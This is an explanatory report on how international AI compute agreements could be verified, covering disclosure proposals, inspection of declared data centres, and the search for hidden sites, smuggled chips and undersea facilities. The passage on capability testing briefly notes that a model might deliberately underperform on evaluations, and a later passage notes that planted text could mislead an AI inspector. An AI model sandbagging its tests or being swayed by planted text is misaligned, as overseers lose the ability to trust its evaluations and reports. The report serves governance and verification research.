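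These duties apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. A small undeclared group of chips could therefore train a modest model, but would take years to break the ban unless its owner secretly linked it to others.

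### Why a treaty against secret projects might need secrets

Limits on compute become weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which requires no permission, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

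Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as chips. The restrictions would cover research on much better training methods, ways of spreading training across many small sites, approaches to AI that don't rely on machine learning, and more efficient chips. The coalition would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Nobody could publish, teach, fund or share the banned work, and each country would need a secure way to contain accidental discoveries.

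Openness about training methods conflicts with safety, because a published method lowers the number of chips a secret project needs, and a smaller project is harder to find. The agreement that forces countries to reveal their data centres would therefore also make them hide knowledge that would help someone build a dangerous AI in a smaller one. MIRI cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. It's not clear that this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

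Secrecy of this kind would create some of the dangers that the treaty was meant to remove. Reports of accidental discoveries would go to a division of the coalition in which every member has a representative, so the most dangerous methods could reach many governments while independent scientists couldn't legally discuss them. Those scientists would also find it harder to challenge a ban. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, to keep the restrictions narrow. But it will often be hard to distinguish improvements to a medical model from improvements to models in general.

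Whether to publish algorithms depends mainly on how well inspectors and intelligence services can find hidden chips. Publishing lets the public check everyone's work, and it gives secret projects little help if nearly all hidden chips can be found. Otherwise, each new method helps those projects. MIRI's rule is also easier to reverse, because governments can publish a secret later. But both plans would let the US and China check each other's chips, so a first agreement could settle how to do that and leave algorithms for later.

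### Smaller steps before a treaty

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) that companies regularly report what share of their computing power goes to each purpose, with outside auditors checking the figures. Companies could begin doing this without a treaty. Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI down needs these audited reports, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that the auditors didn't know about. Delaying large training runs is also not enough, because if research continues in the meantime, improvements accumulate and can produce a sudden leap when training resumes.

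*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that AI companies report how they divide their computing power about every two weeks. In its example, a company spends 64% on making its models more capable and 19% on serving customers. The report would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from work the company classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that readers could judge whether it had classed them honestly. A company could start by including the report in the safety framework that California requires, and later move it to its financial statements, where false figures would carry heavier penalties.

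Such a report reveals very little about methods, which should make it much easier for companies to accept than total research transparency, but it does reveal how hard a company is racing. Charnock and colleagues warned that news of a shift towards internal use could make competitors speed up, and under this plan competitors would get that news every fortnight. The effect should be better if companies also commit to a limit. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI progress by a year. They would use the year to introduce either Plan A or a halt like MIRI's.

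| Design | What must be revealed | To whom | How soon | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | What each country has done to apply it | Other members | Within two years, then periodically | Defence, national security, most early research |
| Total research transparency | Code, experiments and training records | Everyone | Almost at once | Weights, some data and settings |
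| Filtered transparency | All research, then redacted reports | Auditors on site, then the public | Continuously for auditors, periodically for others | Methods, as far as researchers keep them |
| MIRI's draft | Chips, plus code and data for medium-sized runs | The coalition, including the US and China | Before training, with chip lists every 90 days | Banned research, sensitive data |
| Compute reports | Share of computing power by purpose | The public, with more detail for auditors | About every two weeks | Weights, methods, most project details |

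Some support for preparing stronger measures comes from inside the companies. In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). It came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, the computing company Modal Labs, and reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

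Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, which is a much smaller request than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offering to help develop the tools. People who disagree about when to slow down, or whether to publish algorithms, can all support the request because each of their plans needs a way to check what a rival's chips are doing. But the request doesn't commit any company to disclose anything in the meantime.

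Plan A has the US and China reach an agreement before either regulates its own companies seriously. A month after publishing it, the project suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the reverse order may be better. American rules could start sooner and would slow China somewhat too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer advanced methods to steal. Domestic rules would also give auditors practice before they had to convince a foreign government. Like the existing state laws, though, they wouldn't give the US any information about Chinese projects.

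## Checking what a declared data centre is doing

Suppose the US and China have agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the operator of a declared site says it has kept to the limit. The site holds 100,000 chips. Each can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so together they could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year, 13 times the limit. The operator says it used the chips that year for a few small training runs and for customer inference. Inspectors from the other country have to check this without seeing the weights, the training methods or the customers' data.

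### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of its verification research suggests visits like those under the START treaties, in which inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that they also compare the building with its plans, check how the chips are connected and monitor the entrances. Infrared cameras, microphones and motion sensors could detect someone opening a rack without revealing what the chips were computing.

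Inspectors can use the chip count to work out the most computing a site could have done. A site with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the count alone would rule out a violation within a year, provided the site wasn't working with others. The count can't rule out a violation at the site with 100,000 chips, so inspectors would also need to know what those chips did.

Harack and colleagues say an inspector may have to attend every repair to keep the count accurate, but they leave open how much this would slow the site down. Chips could also report their location by answering coded messages, since the delay in the reply limits how far away a chip can be. But MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer from somewhere else.

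Inspectors must also check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a small security processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Inspectors would examine one finished device in 1,000. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one of them 63% of the time. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would need about 8,000 chips, and if each had its own compromised device, the chance of catching at least one would be above 99.9%. But a single compromised device may be enough to leak a model's weights, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

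A cruder option is to restrict how fast groups of chips can communicate, which makes large training runs slow and expensive. Inspectors could check the wiring without learning anything about the operator's work. But such restrictions would also hamper work that the agreement allows, according to Harack and colleagues.

### Recording what the chips did

If the count leaves room for a violation, inspectors need records of the chips' activity. There are three main sources:

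| Source of the record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chip itself | The code and data it ran | Inspectors must trust a complex chip that the other side controls |
| Taps on network cables | Data entering and leaving a group of chips | Work inside the group stays out of sight |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |

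Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have a feature called confidential computing, which isolates a program from the chip's owner and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Harack and colleagues think this could let verification start quickly on an important share of AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. They cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related features. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nine months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed the technology as needing more research before governments could rely on it. The doubts seem justified, because companies designed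 these features to protect customers' data, but under a treaty the features would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

Network taps avoid this problem. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper that MIRI published in June, describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. The design assumes that the US and China will never trust the same chip. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but failed with all but very simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each country therefore relies on its own electronics, and both must trust only simple optical components that either can examine.

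A splitter made from fused glass fibres copies the light in the site's network cable and sends the copy to the inspectors' device. The device turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that would change completely if one bit of the traffic changed. Only the hashes leave the site, and nobody can reconstruct the traffic from them. A second splitter shows the operator everything the device sends out, so the operator can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the device is sending nothing else.

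The operator keeps the original traffic and the inspectors keep the hashes. At this point the inspectors know almost nothing about the work, but the operator can no longer change the record undetected, because altered data wouldn't match the hashes. The operator must commit to the record before knowing which parts the inspectors will check.

For inference, Cankaya would put taps around groups of a few hundred chips. A group of 300 would need about 26 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a prohibited run would have to use many groups and send its intermediate results past the taps. A lower limit would weaken this protection, because the same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, in a little over three months. Newer training methods also let groups of chips exchange results only occasionally, which reduces the suspicious traffic that the taps could detect.

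An operator might try to bypass the taps by sending data over radio or the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could realistically reduce such leaks to less than a kilobit per second, though not to zero. At one kilobit per second, sending out a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 250 years.

Power sensors could provide a separate check. If the chips used much more electricity than the declared work required, inspectors would have reason to suspect hidden work. Harack and colleagues said in 2025 that power readings could not yet reliably distinguish kinds of work, even when nobody was trying to hide anything. Cankaya describes a later demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude classified jobs as training or inference from readings such as power, temperature and memory use. It is still unclear whether such an AI inspector could resist deception.

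### Recomputing a random sample

Next, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. In Cankaya's design, the operator brings the matching data, the model's weights and a list of the settings into a sealed room at the site. The room holds at least three computers, supplied by the operator, the inspectors and a third party. Each one checks the data against the hash, repeats the computation and compares the result with the record. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. The inspectors learn whether the work was what the operator claimed, while the weights and the customers' data stay inside.

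Harack and colleagues would instead do this in a data centre on neutral territory that both countries had inspected. One shared facility is easier to guard than a sealed room at every site, but the operator would have to send its most valuable secrets abroad, even if encrypted. Governments would probably more readily accept sealed rooms on their own soil.

Checking more records raises the chance of catching a false one. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the probability that they find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the site with 100,000 chips, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up about 8% of the year's computing, whether it used nearly every chip for a month or 8,000 chips all year. The table also shows smaller runs, in case the treaty set a lower limit. It assumes that each record covers the same amount of computing and that recomputation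 always exposes a false one.

| Records checked | Secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP (8%) | Secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP (0.8%) | Secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP (0.08%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 55% | 8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 explanation of Cankaya's design, gives the rule of thumb that if n checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. It adds that the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, which is true for limiting the percentage of cheating but not for enforcing a treaty limit in FLOP. Such a limit is a fixed amount of computing, so it is a smaller percentage of a larger site's work. To catch the same run, inspectors would need about ten times as many checks at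 a site with a million chips as at one with 100,000.

The checks also have to be frequent enough to catch a run before it finishes. With 36 checks a week, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching the run on 8,000 chips in its first week. If the run used nearly every chip, almost any record from that week would reveal it.

Even thousands of checks a day need not use much of a data centre's computing power. Zero-knowledge proofs are a slow mathematical method of showing that a computation is correct without revealing its data, so they don't require a sealed room. Cankaya estimates how much computing power they would need. One older Nvidia chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 such chips, equal to 0.05% of the chips at a site with 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. For a model 100 times as large, each proof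 might need ten times as much computing power. These figures are for inference, and the proofs don't yet reproduce a chip's arithmetic exactly.

### When the numbers don't match

An honest record can fail a check because of a fault. If this happened to one honest record in 1,000, 10,000 checks would produce about ten false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every error as cheating, but that a cheat could pass off violations as malfunctions if inspectors excused too many errors. The two sides would need to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance how to investigate a failed check. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown if necessary.

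Rounding is a common cause of innocent mismatches. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips do billions of such additions, in an order that can depend on how many customers' requests they handle together. But if inspectors ignored small differences, an operator could smuggle out information in the last digits.

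*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), another paper by Cankaya, shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding. The operator has to record the type of chip, the software and a few settings, including how many requests the chips processed at once. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with software that isn't yet optimised for speed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper, measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, instead of requiring an exact match. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain.

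Training is harder to recompute than inference. The operator would keep the code, the data and regular snapshots of the weights. Inspectors would rerun training on the declared data from a randomly chosen snapshot and check whether it produced the next one. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, repeating even the training between two snapshots would normally take the entire data centre, because the chips constantly exchange results during training. The newer training methods that make hidden training harder to spot could make this check easier, since inspectors might need to repeat only the work of one group of chips.

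If the computers in the sealed room got different results for a segment, a method called *Verde* (2025) could settle the dispute by having a referee repeat only one operation. It finds the first training step where the results differ, then the single operation within that step where they diverge.

An operator might also fake plausible snapshots without doing the training, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch this. Or it could split a run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP into two declared runs of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and secretly start the second from the weights of the first. Harack and colleagues would require every new model to start from random numbers whose source inspectors could check.

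### How soon and at what cost

The proposals differ on when all this could be ready, partly because some give forecasts and others set targets.

| Proposal | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, counting chips | Almost immediately | No estimate |
| Cankaya, network taps and recomputation | Target of weeks or months | Target below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% |
| Harack and colleagues, several methods | Perhaps months for equipment outside the chip, a few years for the full system | No overall estimate |
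| Aarne and Petrie, a security processor beside each chip | A basic version "relatively quickly", high assurance later | 5% to 10% in an illustrative example |
| Baker and colleagues, six independent methods | No date, depends on research | Up to $120 billion if states had to replace 4 million insecure chips |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that states could evade all the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, but say that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner.

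Tests so far cover only parts of the system. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. The pilot shows that willing partners can do this, but not that the method would stop a hostile state. The engineering company Amodo Design has compared types of network tap and begun experiments on erasing a chip's memory in a way an outsider can confirm. In June 2026, Cankaya's complete design was still on paper, and nobody had built one important part, a device with fixed circuits that removes hidden signals from network traffic.

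Some of the equipment is already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and record traffic on its stock exchange network in Frankfurt. Building the taps may therefore take only months, but convincing two hostile intelligence services that the taps are safe will probably take longer. The full system seems more likely to take a few years than a few weeks, although inspectors could count chips in the meantime.

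### What a verified record leaves out

If the whole system worked, inspectors could establish how much computing a site did, what kind it was, and whether the declared code and data produced a particular model. That would be enough to enforce a compute limit, but a company with unusually good methods could still train the world's most capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and pass every check.

Inspectors could test a model's capabilities in the sealed room. The hashes would help show that it was the model the company used, not a weaker substitute. But MIRI says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and a model might deliberately do badly, so a low score would be weaker evidence than a matching hash.

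Finding out whether an algorithm was new would be even harder. Recomputation can confirm that the declared code produced the model, but someone who knows the field would have to read the code to judge whether it contained a breakthrough. A rival could learn from even a one-word answer that the code contained something worth stealing.

The purpose of a project can be just as hard to see. A model is doing inference both when it designs its own successor and when it answers a customer. Harack and colleagues give the example of a request to find software flaws, which a defender and an attacker could word identically. An AI inspector in the sealed room could check a sample of the records for signs of AI research, but an operator might plant text in the records to mislead it.

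These gaps matter more for a rule against secrecy than for a compute limit. Inspectors checking a limit need only a yes or no, so these systems are designed to release as little information as possible. A disclosure duty, however, requires some facts to reach other people. Recomputation can make those facts believable, for example by repeating a test that a company says it ran on its secret model, or by checking the audited shares of computing power that Lifland proposes. But it won't reveal a capability that nobody asked about. Negotiators would have to decide in advance which facts to demand, and they could miss something important, as the old health regulations missed SARS. Cankaya's design would let inspectors examine old records again with new software, but only if the operator still had the data and both governments agreed to the new questions.

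## Finding undeclared data centres and hidden research

A state that wants to break an agreement can follow the rules at its declared sites and train its model somewhere else. Inspectors cannot check the undeclared site until someone finds it. A smaller building is harder to find, and a state can use one if it accepts a longer training run. This table gives the options for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, again assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

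| Computing power | Length of the run | Electricity with H100s | Electricity with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 130 MW | 80–85 MW |
| 10,000 H100s | 290 days | 13 MW | 8–8.5 MW |
| 1,000 H100s | 8 years | 1.3 MW | 0.8 MW |

The H100 column uses the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s and draws 946 MW excluding cooling, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects about half that power per H100-equivalent for one Google site in 2028. At that rate, the 100,000-chip run would need only 44 MW and the 10,000-chip run 4.4 MW.

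None of these loads would stand out. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers average 157 MW, and Colossus 2 could finish the whole run in under three days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and at least 10,000 above 0.1 MW.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than searching for buildings, because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and again at a declared site, then investigate any that didn't arrive. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If tracking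 failed, governments could stop production altogether.

Chips that companies sold before an agreement are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect about a million to remain unexplained after further work. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would be enough to fill ten sites the size of the largest in the table.

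Smuggling is the best available evidence of how chip tracking fails. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Public allegations account for almost 300,000 of these. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In another, the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has measured how much smuggling comes to light, so Epoch AI assumed a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate based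 on the number of dealers in China gave a similar total, about 700,000 against 530,000, but it also depends on guesses about sales that no reporter saw. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal trade that one of them did not record. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through trade and government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low. The count covered six months and included only chips that the documents named. These methods would work less well against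 a government that falsified its own customs data. China had little reason to do that, since selling the restricted chips is legal there.

Counting servers on site can also fail. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports an allegation that smugglers used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China. Inspectors would have to test that at least a random sample of the chips work.

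Spending can also reveal a hidden data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so a site drawing 85 MW would cost about $3.2 billion. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. However, shell companies can hide the buyer, and a state can hide $3 billion in a military budget.

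It's hard to say whether a treaty would do better than export controls. China's government had no duty to stop these purchases, and under a treaty it would have to help track the chips. But if it decided to cheat, it would have far more resources than a dealer with a few front companies.

### Satellites, heat and electricity

A large AI data centre has cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

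Cooling explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have them. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are much more useful for tracking construction at known sites than for finding unknown ones. In April 2025, for example, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. Aerial photographs of xAI's first Memphis site, also from spring 2025, showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been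 offered permits for only 15. Satellite and aerial images could therefore expose false declarations even if they never revealed a hidden site.

Epoch AI's public search for data centres has improved quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that it had located about 15% of the world's AI computing power by November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. While looking for one Meta site, the researchers came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But the 46% can't be read as the chance of detecting a secret project, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites first and often starts from news reports or company announcements, which a secret project wouldn't provide. Epoch AI also notes that Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling fans, although a single building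 can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Infrared images can reveal that a building is in use. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, published an image of a working data centre in Texas that was sharp enough to distinguish objects 3.5 metres across. The heat shows that machines are running but not what they are doing. This site, for example, belonged to a bitcoin mining company. A state could also build underground or pump the heat into a lake to hide it.

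Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, but so do bitcoin mines, cold stores and some factories. The US alone has 137 known bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could put its data centre inside a power station, where the grid's records might not show it.

### Data centres on the seabed

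Seawater could absorb the heat that would reveal a data centre on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. But Microsoft's capsule drew only 0.24 MW, while the secret site would need 150 to 200 MW. It would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares, and outsiders have not verified any capsule that large underwater.

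Power and cooling would be manageable for a data centre on the seabed, since submarine cables already carry a gigawatt or more. Repairs would be much harder. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix a fault by reseating a connector or cleaning dust off a cable. On the seabed, the operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or repeatedly lift capsules to the surface. Fewer than 1% of Microsoft's underwater servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but filling the capsules with nitrogen doesn't prevent the optical faults that interrupt large training runs.

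Teague and colleagues estimate how much the site would warm the water:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

If a data centre releases 200 MW of heat across a site 100 metres wide, and the heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the rise in water temperature to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Most open coastal water moves faster than that. In a calm inlet or lake the rise could be 0.7°C to 2.4°C, so a state careful to avoid detection would not build there. Satellites once tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km, but that station was about 30 times as powerful and released its heat at the surface.

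Sound is slightly more promising. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. That is inside a country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. The US Navy's network for tracking submarines depends on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound a long way, so it would be little help near the shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, and inspectors would need sonar images of the seabed to tell them apart from a data centre. They could hardly collect these images in secret, so the agreement would have to allow sonar surveys.

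Such a project is easiest to catch during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building the capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay suitable power cables. Satellites can watch the shipyards and track the ships. A state that finished building before an agreement began would avoid being caught this way, though repair vessels would have to keep returning to the site.

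Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in. That seems right, but they calculated these signals and did not test them on real capsules. Their noise estimate could be off by 15 decibels either way. They also considered only the fast option. With 10,000 chips, a state would need about ten capsules and release a tenth of the heat, but it would have to keep them working for almost ten months.

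### People who talk

Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million, according to Wasil and colleagues. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, but someone who exposed a state's secret project would also need a way out of the country. A government can stop its staff from contacting inspectors. Regular private interviews might help, though inspectors can interview only people they know about.

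Past cases don't clearly show how often secret programmes are detected. Spies told Stalin about the Manhattan Project while it was under way. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for more than a decade, even though tens of thousands of people worked on it. A data centre, especially a small one, needs far fewer people than either programme. Intelligence agencies can search without permission, but they often can't share their evidence with other countries.

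### Smaller sites and falling requirements

A state could split the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over several data centres, could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips work together on a large run. Twenty such groups would equal the 100,000-chip site, but each would draw only about 4 MW with newer chips, well below the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site. The main unknown is how much the run would slow down. At half speed it would take 58 days, which a patient state could accept.

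More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the twenty sites, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 1% each, the chance would be 18%. Finding one site might not lead them to the rest.

The search also gets harder as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This is the price of using a model, which cheaper chips and competition also push down, so the compute needed for training may fall more slowly. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that training compute falls threefold each year. The table applies both rates to the 29-day run on H100s.

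| Time from now | If needs fall 3-fold a year | If needs fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 chips, 130 MW | 100,000 chips, 130 MW |
| 1 year | 33,000 chips, 43 MW | 7,700 chips, 10 MW |
| 2 years | 11,000 chips, 14 MW | 590 chips, 0.8 MW |
| 3 years | 3,700 chips, 5 MW | 46 chips, 0.06 MW |

The power needed to run a site with today's dangerous capabilities drops below 10 MW in a little over two years at the slower rate, and in one year at the faster rate. Under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could also train increasingly capable models without having to hide them. Governments could lower the limit, but inspectors would then be looking for sites that resemble thousands of ordinary buildings.

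Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared sites does. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory even if a violation takes only a few, although the work costs more as the rules cover more owners. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so chips from before an agreement would quickly become a small share of total computing power, which would help the trackers. But better AI methods would make those old chips more useful to anyone who had hidden them.

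### Could a large project stay hidden?

Someone would probably find a large secret project, because it would have to hide its chips, billions of dollars in spending, electricity use, cooling, builders and skilled researchers. If five independent detection methods each had a 40% chance of success, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would work. The project would also have to stay hidden for much longer than the training run, since a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build. Once chip tracking started, it could get few new chips, while its rivals kept buying better ones. If declared development continued, a secret project would need hundreds of megawatts to compete with sites like Colossus 2 for the world lead, and outsiders already find sites of that size using commercial images.

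But those outsiders are finding companies that mostly aren't hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they don't rule it out. The five methods wouldn't be independent, because the government hiding the site would control the electricity records, customs, banks, airspace and workers. If it could defeat one method, it could probably defeat several. It could finish its building before the agreement took effect, or put the chips in an existing factory. Iraq hid much of its nuclear weapons work at a site that inspectors regularly visited. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips without a government's resources.

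The type of agreement probably matters most. If countries must reveal their projects but may keep developing AI, a hidden project needs to be enormous to get ahead, and its rivals have a good chance of finding it. If the agreement also stops declared projects from advancing, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could eventually take the lead, and nobody can guarantee finding a site that small.

### Discoveries that leave no trace

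A state can also hide a better training method, which a researcher can memorise and take out of the building. An advance as large as the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, would reduce a 100,000-chip project to about 14,000 chips. Testing an idea usually takes chips, but the first tests can be small, and a state could run them at a declared site as part of permitted work.

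The remaining clues to hidden research are mainly human. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed call for monitoring where AI researchers work, which could show that a group had suddenly disappeared into a government project. A sudden halt in publications alerted Georgy Flyorov to the American atomic bomb, but it would be a weaker clue in AI because companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. An insider or a spy could reveal a particular discovery, but searching for hidden research may be hard to distinguish from stealing it.

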